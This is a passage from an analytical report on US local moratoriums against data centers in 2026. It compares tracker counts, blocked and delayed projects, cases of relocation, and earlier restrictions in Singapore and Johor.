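| 0.8 | 5 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 15 |

When few projects are relocated or replaced, cancellation accounts for nearly all of the loss, and the length of the delay has little effect. Delay accounts for more of the loss than cancellation once r exceeds H / (H + d), which is about 0.77 for an 18-month delay and about 0.63 for a three-year delay. In the bottom row, developers or their rivals eventually build every real project, as Goreham would expect, but an 18-month delay still causes a loss of 7.5 gigawatt-years.

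The choice of H matters as much. In the example, cancellation removes 2 gigawatt-years over two years and delay removes 6. Over ten years, cancellation removes 10 and delay still removes 6, because a late data center stops adding to the loss once it opens. Delay is therefore the main concern for someone worried about the next generation of AI models, while cancellation is the main concern for someone planning a power grid for the 2030s.

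For simplicity, the formula counts time from each project's planned opening date and assumes that the whole project opens at once, although large campuses open in phases. It also uses the same value of d for every project, although a move to the next county may take a few months and a new power connection several years. A more careful estimate would apply the formula to each project separately and add the results.

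### Finding the value of r

Depp writes that when a government prohibits a data center, the facility "simply goes elsewhere", which amounts to assuming r = 1. But Depp also argues that delay can destroy a project. Both claims can hold only if other companies build replacements for the destroyed projects, so Depp's argument depends on replacement as well as relocation.

How easily other projects can replace a blocked one depends on what is scarce. Makers of large electrical equipment have orders for three to four years ahead, and Knuhtsen and colleagues note that if a buyer drops out, its slot goes to the next in line. If equipment limits how much the industry can build, a blocked project frees a transformer for another data center, and r is high. If sites with power are the limit, no other site is available to use the transformer, and r is low. The value of r can also fall as moratoriums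 spread. Marchant (2026) reports in *As data centers weigh on Utahns’ minds, another county has hit pause* that a large project in Utah led the neighboring county to pause data centers.

To measure relocation, researchers would need a list of blocked projects with each one's developer, intended customer, capacity and planned opening date. They would then follow the developers and customers for several years to see what they built. Much of this information is private. Latitude Media reports that load requests, unlike requests to connect power plants, have no standard disclosure rules. Wood Mackenzie's *US utility large-load pipelines* notes that utilities do not disclose individual entries to and exits from their pipelines. Freed and a former federal energy regulator have proposed publishing each project's owner, location and size. A rule requiring developers to list all their pending requests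 would help even more, because researchers could then tell a duplicate request from a project that moved.

A list would still not show what would have happened without the refusal. Close votes could partly show this, because a developer who loses a rezoning 3-2 probably resembles one who wins 3-2. Researchers could compare how much capacity the two groups open at all their sites over the next five years. If the losers open nearly as much, most of their projects relocated. But this comparison misses replacement by other companies, and it would mislead if the winners took some of the losers' customers. To measure replacement, researchers would have to compare regions with many refusals to regions with few, and capacity moving between regions could distort even that comparison.

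The national total cannot show whether moratoriums halt construction or relocate it, because the total would probably rise whatever the value of r. US grid power supplied to data centers, including cryptocurrency mining, grew by 25% in 2025 to about 64.4 GW, according to S&P Global's *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026). If that pace continued and opposition cancelled 5 GW of the next year's growth outright, r would be zero, but the total would still rise by about 17%.

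New proposals are no better as evidence. Uptime Institute counted 84 new projects above 100 MW worldwide in the first half of 2026 (*Giant data centers 1H26*, 2026), but these may include second attempts by developers who had lost a site. A slowdown would also be ambiguous. Additions to the US pipeline fell by 19% in the first quarter of 2026, which Connelly attributes to developers focusing on projects they already had, in response to both regulation and grid limits.

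## How much of the country the moratoriums cover

Estimates of how many places have a moratorium vary about tenfold. On July 29, 2026, the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, identified 54 local moratoriums, S&P Global reported. The Information had reported more than 300 bans and moratoriums a month earlier, and by August Tom's Hardware reported more than 500 bans nationwide. The capacity that moratoriums affect matters more than their number. SemiAnalysis estimated in October that about 21 GW of data centers lay in areas with local moratoriums, and that only about 2.3 GW of this was likely to open late.

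### Why the counts differ

Some trackers count proposals as well as moratoriums in force. GatherGov, a company that monitors local government meetings for developers, announced in September that 632 jurisdictions had "hit pause". But *Data Center Moratorium 2026 Tracker* (Adhikari, 2026) reports that only 270 of them had adopted a moratorium and 25 had extended one. In the rest, an official had proposed a moratorium or staff were studying one. GatherGov used an AI model to classify the meeting records. Its categories add up to 647, so it probably counted some jurisdictions twice.

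The National League of Cities' August tracker listed 76 places that had tried to adopt a moratorium or a permanent ban, most of them successfully, according to Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds*. Only three had permanent bans. In California, CalMatters' *California cities pull the plug on data centers* (2026) counted at least 26 resolutions, moratoriums or bans "passed or proposed" since June.

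Other trackers also count moratoriums that have ended. *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026), a dataset built from about 4,400 local documents, listed 222 moratoriums by April. Of these, 148 were in force, 24 were pending and 50 had expired or been replaced or rescinded. The dataset also covers solar and wind farms, battery storage and cryptocurrency mining, so fewer than 148 data center moratoriums were in force in April. According to *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* (Chang, 2026), The Information's count went back to 2023 and combined temporary and permanent measures.

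News outlets can also change what a number means when they repeat it. In spring, a dashboard run by the investment firm Interconnected Capital showed 50 active moratoriums and four permanent bans, along with proposals and expired measures, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center bans are rapidly multiplying across the US*. Deseret News (2026) reported 69 active moratoriums from the same dashboard, but 69 was probably the total number of entries of all kinds. By early August, the dashboard showed 183 moratoriums, according to Interconnected's *Fear of AI Bubble Could Pop the Bubble*.

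Moratorium counts can easily miss small places. The National League of Cities found 76 attempts nationwide, while a Georgia Tech tracker found almost 40 approved moratoriums in Georgia alone. GatherGov tracks cities and counties, but in states such as Michigan many townships control their own zoning. Bommarito's dataset groups an unstated number of Michigan moratoriums into a single row.

The most recent counts are also far apart. On October 7, Scripps News' *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026) counted towns, cities and counties with either a moratorium or a ban. At the end of the month, Davis and Olson (2026), in *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping*, wrote of more than 300 local moratoriums and charted Bommarito's updated data, which showed 173 new moratoriums in June. If 173 were added in one month, the total by October was probably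 well above 300, and nearly 500 is plausible. The tracker that Lansing cited in December had almost 600 entries, but it includes other regulations.

| Count | Date in 2026 | Number | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bommarito | April | 222 | Pending, active and ended moratoriums, including those on energy projects and crypto mining |
| The Information | June | More than 300 | Moratoriums and permanent bans since 2023 |
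| Bipartisan Policy Center | July | 54 | Local moratoriums |
| Interconnected | Early August | 183 | Moratoriums on its dashboard |
| National League of Cities | August | 76 | Attempted moratoriums and permanent bans |
| GatherGov | September | 632 | Moratoriums adopted, extended, proposed or under study |
| Scripps News | October 7 | Nearly 500 | Places with a moratorium or ban |
| Davis and Olson | October 31 | More than 300 | Local moratoriums |

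Even by the higher counts, a small minority of local governments have moratoriums. Of the more than 9,000 cities and counties that GatherGov monitors, 295, or about 3%, had adopted or extended one by early September. This share is a crude measure of coverage, though, because it gives a small town as much weight as a county with several thousand acres of industrial land.

### What a typical moratorium does

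Most moratoriums run for six to 18 months, and 12 months is the most common initial term, according to Adhikari. Shorter ones are often emergency measures. California lets cities adopt an urgent moratorium for 45 days and then extend it to about two years in total. Morgan County, Georgia, chose 120 days to give its staff time to write an ordinance, and Charlotte chose 150 days.

Moratoriums differ in which data centers they cover. Tulsa's had no size threshold, while Montgomery County's applies to data centers of 25 MW or more. Rio Grande County, Colorado, paused data centers for a year and banned hyperscale ones outright. North Mankato, Minnesota, drafted a moratorium aimed at facilities that use a lot of water. A 25 MW threshold exempts a company's server building but does little to limit a moratorium's effect on AI computing, since new developments commonly need 100 MW or more.

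Moratoriums often last longer than their stated term. DeKalb County's 100-day pause of June 2025 now runs through March 2027, and the county must review a study before lifting it. *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that the council in Edmond, Oklahoma, voted 5-0 on November 9 to extend its moratorium to June 30, 2027. While it lasts, the city will not accept rezoning or building-permit applications to build, expand or operate a data center.

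GatherGov found 25 extensions, five repeals and three expirations in 2026. These counts are weak evidence of how the rest will end, because most moratoriums are too new to have reached their first deadline. If most of the 173 adopted in June 2026 have one-year terms, their councils will have to decide around June 2027 whether to extend them, replace them with permanent rules or let them lapse.

Some moratoriums end as the officials who passed them said they would. Social Circle, Georgia, let its moratorium lapse after passing data center regulations, and Logan County, Colorado, moved to adopt permanent rules so that it could lift its own. In June 2026, by contrast, more than 88% of voters in Monterey Park, California, approved a permanent ban that only another public vote can undo.

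WilmerHale advises developers that the rules written during a pause may matter more than the pause. Under the setback Tulsa's planners suggested, for example, a square parcel with homes along every side would need to be larger than about 207 acres to have room for a building. A city can therefore end its moratorium on schedule and still have few sites where a data center is legal.

### How much of the pipeline is affected

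Estimating how much capacity a moratorium affects requires checking each project's location, permits and schedule. SemiAnalysis did this in September and expected delays to only 1.5 GW of the roughly 20 GW under local restrictions (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen 2026, *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*). By mid-October, the estimate had risen to about 2.3 GW out of 21, in three projects (Tom's Hardware, *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*). Both figures are for local moratoriums, and the October figure explicitly excludes a pause on state permits in Texas.

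A moratorium may not delay every project in its area. A county's moratorium may cover only unincorporated land, while the project is inside a city. The developer may already have the permits that the county has stopped issuing, or may not need them until the moratorium is over. For example, a developer who plans to apply for a building permit in September 2027 loses no time to a pause that ends that June. A developer who still needs a rezoning would probably be delayed for most of the pause.

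The share of the pipeline in moratorium areas depends on which projects are counted. SemiAnalysis expects about 38 GW to open in 2027 and another 62 GW in 2028. If the 21 GW in moratorium areas is mostly due in those years, it makes up about a fifth of that roughly 100 GW, and about 2% of the total is likely to be late.

Cleanview's list of projects is much longer. *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers* (Thomas, 2026) gives 158.6 GW as 41% of planned capacity, which implies a total of about 387 GW. The 21 GW is only about 5% of that total. A further 56.7 GW is under construction. The comparison with SemiAnalysis's own forecast is more useful, because many projects on Cleanview's list will never be built and SemiAnalysis would not have counted all of them in its 21 GW.

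The estimate of 2.3 GW is probably too low to capture the moratoriums' full effect. It depends partly on pauses ending on time, because some projects avoid delay only if they need no approval before the pause expires. If more councils extend their pauses, as Edmond and DeKalb County did, some of those projects will be late too. The estimate also excludes any projects that a moratorium deterred, and it rose by about half in roughly a month. Even so, the true figure would have to be several times higher for local moratoriums to affect most of the capacity in the areas they cover.

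### Where the moratoriums are

*Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that by August, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause data centers. The states with the most moratorium activity are mostly not the ones where developers plan to build the most. In GatherGov's September count, Georgia led with 45 jurisdictions that had adopted, proposed or begun studying a moratorium, followed by North Carolina with 39, Florida with 37, Wisconsin with 36 and New Jersey with 33. Only Georgia is also among the leading building states in Construction Dive's figures (Virginia, Texas, Georgia, Ohio and Indiana).

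Georgia is the best place to look for an effect of local moratoriums on a major data center market. Developers have 20.2 GW planned there, according to Thomas, nearly as much as the 21.9 GW in Ohio. Each of Georgia's 159 counties has its own commission, so developers can apply and opponents can campaign in many places. A moratorium there does not always end in a refusal, as Coweta County showed.

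Texas has 88.4 GW of planned capacity, close to a quarter of the national total, but its counties generally lack the power to zone. WilmerHale reports that a developer sued Hill County on that ground for $100 million, then dropped the case in exchange for $100,000 in legal fees after the county rescinded its moratorium. Texas cities can zone, and San Marcos voted 4-3 in June to ban data centers in every district. But nobody had proposed one inside the city limits, and at least two proposed sites were just outside them, in unincorporated Hays County, where the ban does not apply.

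The gap between moratoriums and construction also appears within states. *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas* (Tilton, 2026) reports that local bans are mostly in metropolitan areas, while more new facilities are going to rural ones. Goreham would expect this pattern if opposition were pushing projects out of the suburbs. But it is weak evidence for relocation, because a campus of several hundred acres is easier to fit in a rural county whether or not the nearest city has a moratorium.

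Moratoriums also cluster, because officials copy their neighbors. The city council in El Monte, California, used neighboring Montebello's 45-day ordinance as a template when it considered its own moratorium. Within months, Florida went from almost no discussion of moratoriums to 37 jurisdictions in a formal process, many of them next to one another. Adhikari found direct references to another place's moratorium in only 88 of the 1,030 jurisdictions where the subject had come up, but officials can copy an ordinance without mentioning it in a meeting. A cluster is worse for a developer than the same number of scattered moratoriums, because it closes nearby sites that could use the same power lines and utility agreement.

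### Moratoriums with no project to stop

Many moratoriums apply where no developer has filed a plan. In Maine, towns such as Dover-Foxcroft adopted pauses although a large data center was unlikely to come. The state as a whole has little development to stop. Its legislature passed a moratorium on data centers above 20 MW, which the governor vetoed in April, according to the Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud*. SemiAnalysis put the capacity affected at less than 5 MW, according to Huxiu's *美国数据中心建设放缓恐慌被指误判* (2026), a Chinese summary of the firm's work. Any single data center covered by the moratorium would exceed that estimate, so the firm may have counted only capacity due in 2026. Even so, the amount is far smaller than Project Sail's 900 MW.

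Escondido, California, adopted a 45-day moratorium and noted that it had no pending applications. By September, moratoriums adopted before any application had become common enough that Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) described them as a new phase in data center politics, with examples from Alaska to Florida. A council that acts this early faces less risk of a lawsuit, because no developer has yet spent millions of dollars on a site.

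Other governments act because of a particular proposal. Monterey Park's ban grew out of opposition to a data center planned on Saturn Avenue, which the developer later withdrew. In Clay County, Florida, the planning commission confirmed that it could not approve pending applications during the moratorium. Chatham County's pause covers a planned 750 MW project, and Imperial County's covers what would be California's largest data center. Each of these two pauses could affect more capacity than dozens of small-town pauses combined.

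The moratoriums with the most capacity at stake are the ones that developers challenge, as one did in Hill County. Adhikari writes that Olive Branch, Mississippi, overturned its moratorium almost immediately after a developer sued, and that a court reportedly invalidated Imperial County's. These moratoriums may therefore be less likely to last than those that block no projects.

Adhikari argues that places with a pending application tend to choose permanent bans, while places that act before one is filed tend to choose pauses. San Marcos is an exception because it has a permanent ban but no application. No public tracker reports how many moratoriums of each kind exist. But across more than 300 moratoriums, SemiAnalysis found only three projects likely to be late, so the great majority of moratoriums are not delaying any project the firm follows.

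A moratorium in a town with no proposals can still affect where developers build later. When a county refuses a data center, the developer looks for another site, and a town that has already paused applications is unavailable. One such town makes almost no difference to a developer who can search several states, but moratoriums in several neighboring counties with good power connections could limit the search considerably, even if none of those counties had applications when they adopted them.

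## What happened to blocked projects

Few moratoriums applied to a pending project, so most of the evidence about what developers do after losing a site comes from denials, withdrawals and lawsuits. Several organizations add up the value of affected projects, and one put the total for 2025 above $150 billion. These totals combine abandoned projects with delayed ones, and they do not show where developers went next. In the first widely quoted total, one Arizona project made up almost four-fifths of the value listed as blocked. Its developer withdrew that project and announced a similar one nearby three months later.

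### What the trackers count

The most quoted figures come from Data Center Watch, which belongs to the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Its first report covered the 28 states where Amazon, Google, Meta or Microsoft had data centers above 50 MW in planning or development. Between May 2024 and March 2025, Data Center Watch's researchers searched local news, government filings, petitions, social media and official statements. They found that opposition had blocked or delayed 16 projects, worth $64 billion, over about two years.

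Data Center Watch calls a project blocked if its development has definitively stopped, either because officials refused a permit or because the developer withdrew in response to opposition. A delayed project has fallen behind its original schedule, but the developer is still seeking approval. Six of the 16 projects, worth $18 billion, were blocked, and the other ten, worth $46 billion, were delayed. One Virginia project, the $24.7 billion Prince William Digital Gateway, accounted for more than half of the delayed value, and opponents were fighting it in court.

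The dollar values are rough. Three of the delayed projects had no disclosed value. The list gives $79 million for a four-story data center in Santa Clara, California, but that is what the developer, GI Partners, paid for the property. The finished building would cost far more.

Data Center Watch also warns that attributing delays only to opposition "oversimplifies a complex landscape". Utilities, incentives, infrastructure and the wider market all affect a project's schedule. In February 2026, the research firm Sightline Climate forecast that 30–50% of the 16 GW of data center capacity due to open that year would be late. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reports that the firm's reasons included limited power, shortages of grid equipment and community opposition. SemiAnalysis disputed delays on that scale, but even if fewer projects are late, it is still hard to tell how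 much of the delay opposition caused.

Data Center Watch's later totals are harder to interpret because its free summaries since the first report do not separate blocked projects from delayed ones, and it sells its project-level data. Its *Q2 2025 UPDATE* lists 20 projects worth $98 billion as blocked or delayed in about three months. The *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE* gives two totals for the whole year, $152 billion and $156 billion, and Fortune reported that the higher one covered at least 48 projects. The total was about $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $68 billion, across 45 projects, in the second. The first report and the 2025 total also overlap by about three months, so adding them would count some projects twice.

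Heatmap Pro, the research arm of the news site Heatmap, counts only cancellations. It found two in 2023, six in 2024 and 25 in 2025, according to Uptime Institute's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026). Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) reported that the 25 projects would have used at least 4.7 GW. Heatmap's *How the Tech Industry Is Responding to Data Center Backlash* reported that nearly 100 projects met some opposition that year, so for every project that developers cancelled, about three others were contested but not cancelled.

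Heatmap's *Local Opposition to Data Centers Explodes in 2026* (2026) reports at least 20 cancellations in the first quarter of 2026, worth more than $41.7 billion and totaling at least 3.5 GW. Heatmap Pro compiled them from press accounts, public records and project announcements. Their value is about 32% of the $130 billion that Data Center Watch counted as blocked or delayed in the same quarter. This is only a rough split because the two lists do not match project by project, but it is close to the 28% of value that Data Center Watch classed as blocked in its first report. So about 70% of the money in a typical "blocked or delayed" total probably belongs to projects whose developers have not given up.

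A third count, by Gutierrez for Carbon Direct, a climate consultancy now called Relae, covers 46 projects valued at $137–172 billion. It includes only projects that had at least 100 MW of announced load or were explicitly meant for AI, and only if opposition directly caused the denial, political reversal or stall. It therefore excludes projects that failed for lack of a grid connection.

This test is stricter than Data Center Watch's, but the study used Data Center Watch as a source, so the two counts are not independent. The study also reports six cancellations in 2024, 25 in 2025 and more than 20 in early 2026, which add up to at least 51, five more than its dataset contains. The 2024 and 2025 figures match Heatmap's, so the annual series may come from a different list.

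Relae counted 16 projects stopped by community opposition in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier (Johnson 2026, *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*), but fewer than the 20 Heatmap found in the first quarter. Johnson gives the value of projects withdrawn or stalled since 2024 as $271 million. This must be an error for $271 billion, because Relae put the third quarter alone at $64 billion.

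| Tracker | Period | Projects | Size | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | About two years to March 2025 | 16 | $64 billion | $18 billion blocked, $46 billion delayed |
| Data Center Watch | Second quarter of 2025 | 20 | $98 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| Data Center Watch | All of 2025 | At least 48 | $152 billion or $156 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| Data Center Watch | First quarter of 2026 | At least 75 | About $130 billion | Blocked or delayed |
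| Data Center Watch | Second quarter of 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| Heatmap Pro | All of 2025 | At least 25 | At least 4.7 GW | Cancelled |
| Heatmap Pro | First quarter of 2026 | At least 20 | $41.7 billion, at least 3.5 GW | Cancelled |
| Carbon Direct | January 2024 to mid-May 2026 | 46 | $137–172 billion | Cancelled, withdrawn or stalled |
| Relae | Third quarter of 2026 | 16 | $64 billion | Stopped |

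These amounts are small next to what developers plan to build. Industrial Info counted 2,441 US data centers, worth $2.48 trillion, due to start construction between 2026 and 2028. Data Center Watch's totals for the first two quarters of 2026 come to $198 billion, or about 8% of that $2.48 trillion.

The share of planned capacity that was cancelled depends on how much of the pipeline is real. The American Public Power Association reported Wood Mackenzie's estimate that the disclosed US pipeline reached 241 GW at the end of 2025, with a third of it under active development. The cancellations Heatmap counted from January 2025 to March 2026 total at least 8.2 GW, which is about 3% of the whole pipeline or about 10% of the active part. The 10% figure is fairer if the cancelled projects were serious, and the 3% figure is fairer if many of them were speculative.

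### The $64 billion misunderstanding

*US Data Center Construction Drops for First Time Since 2020*, a blog post by the vendor Introl, states that "54 local moratoriums has blocked or delayed $64 billion in projects". But the $64 billion figure is Data Center Watch's first total, which was complete by March 2025, before the 2026 wave of moratoriums began.

No moratorium stopped any of the 16 projects behind the $64 billion figure. The closest case was in Peculiar, Missouri, where the city banned data centers by removing them from its zoning code. The other developers faced denials, postponed hearings, lawsuits or hostile new councils, or withdrew before a vote. Relae's estimate for the third quarter of 2026 is also $64 billion, but it is a separate figure.

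Headlines also tend to drop the word "delayed". Tom's Hardware's *More than 75 data center build-outs worth $130 billion* called the projects "successfully blocked" in its headline, although its text correctly said blocked or delayed. A reader who takes the headline literally would overestimate that quarter's cancellations about threefold, judging by Heatmap's count.

### Thirteen projects after they were blocked

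The table follows individual projects from their first serious setback to the latest known state. The last three met a moratorium.

| Project | Size | Setback | Latest known state | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tract, Goodyear and Buckeye, Arizona | $14 billion | Withdrew in May 2024 before a rezoning | Announced a similar project in the Buckeye area in August 2024 | Relocation |
| DC Blox, Henrico County, Virginia | $500 million, 50 MW | Withdrew in November 2024 | Announced a smaller building on the same site in February 2025 | Part delay, part cancellation |
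| Provident, Chesterton, Indiana | $1.3 billion | Withdrew in June 2024 | Withdrew a second proposal, in Burns Harbor, in October 2024; no new plan by March 2025 | Cancellation so far |
| Diode Ventures, Peculiar, Missouri | $1.5 billion | City banned data centers in October 2024 | No successor known | Cancellation |
| Project Jarvis, near Port St. Lucie, Florida | $13.5 billion, up to 1 GW | Lost a planning vote in October 2025 | Withdrew in February 2026; no successor known | Cancellation |
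| Matthews, North Carolina | Not known | Developers pulled it before an October 2025 vote | No successor known | Cancellation |
| GI Partners, Santa Clara, California | Land worth $79 million | Planning commission refused a permit in March 2024 | City council approved it in August 2024 | Delay of five months |
| Starwood, Fairfax County, Virginia | $165 million | Deferred indefinitely in November 2022 | Initial approval in September 2024; power lines undecided in March 2025 | Delay of about two years or more |
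| Amazon, Warrenton, Virginia | 220,000 square feet | Court order stalled it for at least a year | Among Gutierrez's cancelled or stalled projects in July 2026 | Delay, possibly cancellation |
| Saline, Michigan | $16 billion | Residents voted against it | Construction began weeks later | Delay of weeks |
| Prologis, Coweta County, Georgia | $17 billion, 900 MW | 180-day moratorium in May 2025 | County approved the rezoning in April 2026 | Delay of up to 11 months |
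| Hut 8, Logan County, Illinois | $5 billion | 12-month moratorium in May 2026 | State's attorney declared the moratorium invalid by early July | Delay of about two months |
| ECO TIP West, Chatham County, North Carolina | 750 MW | County moratorium | Developer is challenging the moratorium in court | Delay so far |

Tract's project is the clearest case of relocation. Residents near the first site objected to the height of the buildings, the noise and the demand on local resources, and pressed officials to refuse the rezoning. Tract withdrew, worked with the authorities on another site near Buckeye's airport and won the mayor's support before announcing the new plan. Three months passed between the public withdrawal and the announcement, which gives little indication of when the capacity will open. Tract may have intended to develop the second site anyway.

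If a developer withdraws a project and proposes a similar one nearby, Data Center Watch treats the second as a distinct project, so its totals don't show the move. Tract's $14 billion therefore stayed in the blocked total after the company found another site. Gutierrez's study also lists a Tract project in Buckeye among its cancelled, withdrawn or stalled cases.

The rule can also count one developer's search twice. Provident dropped its plan for a data center in Chesterton, Indiana, after residents objected to the likely effects on air, water, wildlife and property values. It also proposed one in nearby Burns Harbor, where opponents delayed it through the summer of 2024. The list includes Chesterton as a blocked project and Burns Harbor as a delayed one, though Provident may have wanted only one data center in the area.

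DC Blox returned with a smaller plan for the site it had left. Its first plan, for up to 195,000 square feet, needed a rezoning. The second was for a single-story, 65,000-square-foot building, farther from homes, on a part of the property that needed no rezoning. DC Blox therefore avoided the discretionary vote, although the county still had to approve a site plan. If power use fell in proportion to floor area, the second plan kept about 17 MW of the original 50 MW, and 33 MW was cancelled. Data Center Watch still listed the project as blocked, although a revived project would count as delayed under its own definitions.

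Two of the six projects that Data Center Watch called blocked in March 2025, Tract's and DC Blox's, had already come back in some form. Together they account for about four-fifths of the $18 billion in the blocked category.

### Projects that stayed and projects that vanished

Many early refusals come from planning or zoning commissions, which elected officials can overrule. Santa Clara's city council approved GI Partners' data center five months after the planning commission refused it. In Fort Worth, Texas, the zoning commission narrowly voted against a $750 million campus in July 2024, and the city council approved the zoning two months later. A 300 MW project in Powhatan County, Virginia, was deferred in July 2024 and approved 3-2 in October. A tracker that records such votes when they happen will list some projects as blocked or delayed that are approved within months.

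Approval does not always end the delay. After Fairfax County gave Starwood's project initial approval, opponents shifted to opposing the new substation and transmission lines it needed. In King George County, Virginia, a newly elected board voted to renegotiate a $6 billion Amazon project that the previous board had approved. In Warrenton, every council member who had supported Amazon's data center eventually lost their seat.

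In these cases, developers that owned their land mostly stayed and fought, though the cases are few and the ownership of several other sites is unknown. Amazon had already paid $39 million for its land in Warrenton, and GI Partners had also bought its property before the refusal. Amazon also kept its plan for a 52-acre site in Manassas, Virginia, after the planning commission voted 6-1 against it. Owners may have stayed because leaving would mean selling land that may be worth much less without permission for a data center, whereas a developer with only an option can let it expire.

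When a project vanished, local opposition was usually so strong that the developer had no realistic chance of approval. In Cascade Locks, Oregon, voters recalled two port officials who had supported a $100 million data center, and the new board cancelled it a month later. In Matthews, a suburb of Charlotte, the mayor told the developers that they faced unanimous defeat. He described the messages from residents as "999 to one against", Fortune (2026) reported. Goreham's argument depends on tax revenue winning towns over, but it failed to do so in Matthews, where the project would have funded half of the city's budget.

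Project Jarvis also failed despite concessions. The developers had agreed to supply their own water facilities and to set the 60-foot buildings back far enough that drivers could not see them. After losing the planning vote, they kept the application active for about four months, then withdrew it when Governor Ron DeSantis proposed AI regulation in the state legislature. Heatmap called it the largest project cancelled in the quarter, and it made up almost a third of the value of the 20 cancellations.

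Jarvis and Tract's Arizona campus were of similar value, but only Tract's campus is known to have moved, so size alone does not determine whether a project can find another site. Tract had a supportive mayor in the same area, while the Florida developers faced uncertainty from the state government that they could not have avoided by moving to another Florida county.

Failing to find a replacement for a blocked project is only weak evidence that none exists. According to Carbon Direct's *Why AI data centers are being blocked*, developers often sign nondisclosure agreements with local officials and use shell companies that conceal the eventual user. If the intended tenant of Project Jarvis leased space in Texas under another company's name, public records might never link that lease to the project. In the table, "cancellation" means that the project ended at its site and no replacement is publicly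 known.

The same secrecy makes it harder to estimate how far projects move. Tract stayed in the same area, Provident tried a nearby town, and the project that met resistance in Memphis crossed into Mississippi. Short moves make commercial sense because a developer may be able to keep its utility, contractors and knowledge of local officials. But they are the easiest moves for reporters to notice. A project that moved a thousand miles and changed its name would look like a cancellation and an unrelated proposal.

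### Moratoriums compared with denials

Denials and withdrawals still stop more known projects than general prohibitions do. Of the 16 projects in Relae's count for the third quarter of 2026, local governments formally denied seven and stopped four through zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five (McLaren, 2026, *Data center cancellations double*). The count does not list moratoriums separately. Some of the zoning bans may have been moratoriums, and a moratorium may have prompted some of the withdrawals. Even if all four bans were moratoriums, they would account for only a quarter of the total, although hundreds of places had adopted moratoriums by then.

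Some counties adopt a moratorium after denying a project. Monroe and Jones counties in Georgia both denied data centers in 2025 and then adopted moratoriums, Carbon Direct reports. The denials had already blocked the existing projects, so the moratoriums applied to later proposals. A tracker of cancelled projects would attribute both cancellations to the denials and none to the moratoriums.

Denials and moratoriums also give developers different reasons to leave. After a denial, a developer may find the same officials just as hostile to a second application. A developer facing a moratorium may prefer to wait for it to end or to sue. Fortune (2026) reports that developers sued in Chatham County, and over a zoning decision in Saline Township, Michigan.

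None of the projects known to have met a moratorium is known to have left because of it. Prologis waited out Coweta County's pause and then won its rezoning, though hearings would have taken up some of its 11 months anyway. Hut 8 lost about two months in Logan County. Hill County, Texas, rescinded its moratorium after about a month. But projects big enough to attract reporters have developers who can afford lawyers, and smaller developers may have left unnoticed.

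A long enough moratorium has the same effect as denying every site, because few developers would hold an option on land for years while they wait. Independence County, Arkansas, adopted one in August 2026 that runs through 2031, citing its limited water supply, according to Data Center Watch.

The national totals do not yet show moratoriums increasing the number of blocked projects. Data Center Watch counted 75 blocked projects in the first quarter of 2026 and 45 in the second, although local governments adopted 173 moratoriums in June alone. Many of those moratoriums came too late in the quarter to have had much effect. The 45 projects made up more than half of the large developments that Data Center Watch began tracking in the quarter, so the fall does not mean opposition became less effective.

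Some moratoriums have closed off sites near a contested project. In June, after Google proposed a $2 billion data center in Hermantown, Minnesota, the neighboring city of Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium. Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month moratorium in August because developers had approached surrounding towns, although none had made a proposal in Harpersville. If Google lost its Hermantown site, it could not apply in Superior until the moratorium there ended. Tract, by contrast, had a willing city nearby and announced a second site in only three months.

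## Earlier moratoriums in Singapore, Amsterdam and Dublin

The US moratoriums of 2026 are too recent to show where most developers will build instead. Singapore, Amsterdam and Dublin began restricting new data centers between 2019 and 2021, so their results cover several years. Singapore's pause sent developers to the neighboring Malaysian state of Johor, which probably gained far more capacity than Singapore lost. Amsterdam's pause lasted only a year, but stricter limits followed. The grid operator refused new connections around Dublin from late 2021, but Irish data centers used nearly twice as much electricity four years later because the refusals did not apply to projects that already had connection agreements.

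### Singapore and Johor

Singapore's moratorium covered the whole country. According to the Economic Development Board (EDB), the government told the industry in 2019 of a "temporary pause" in data center growth. The government was concerned about the industry's land, water and energy use and its carbon emissions. Data Centre Magazine's *Singapore invites applications for new data centres* reports that developers could not start new data centers but completed some existing projects and expansions.

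Singapore's government began taking applications again on July 20, 2022, through a competition for a small amount of capacity. IMDA's *Summary of Pilot DC-CFA Key Parameters & Criteria* (2022) lists the conditions, which included a Platinum rating under a green certification scheme. Four operators won about 80 MW in total, according to EDB's *Four data centre proposals selected* (2023). Mingtiandi's *Singapore launches application process for 200MW of new data centres* describes a second competition that ran through March 2026. Together, the two rounds offered about 280 MW, less than a third of the 900 MW planned for Project Sail in Georgia.

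Johor is across a one-kilometer causeway from Singapore. It had a reported 10 MW in operation around 2020 (Mallesons, *Can the data centre goldrush go green*). AsiaOne's *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026) quotes an estimate by the property consultancy JLL that planned projects would raise capacity eightfold to 7,000 MW, which implies that Johor had roughly 875 MW by July 2026. Some published totals are higher because they include early-stage plans. TechRepublic's *Malaysia Data Center Growth Surges as Johor Capacity Tightens* gives a pipeline of 8,542 MW but says buyers cannot use that capacity yet.

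AsiaOne describes Johor as the $35 billion beneficiary of Singapore's moratorium. The timing partly supports this. The market research firm DC Byte (2024) found that Johor's total data center capacity, including early plans, had passed 1,500 MW by February 2024, with most of the growth coming in the previous three years. But EdgeProp's *New data centre demand has not stopped benefit Johor* dates the start of Malaysia's boom to the end of 2022, when Singapore was already taking applications again. Singapore's later quota of 60 MW a year may therefore have sent more projects to Johor than the pause itself did.

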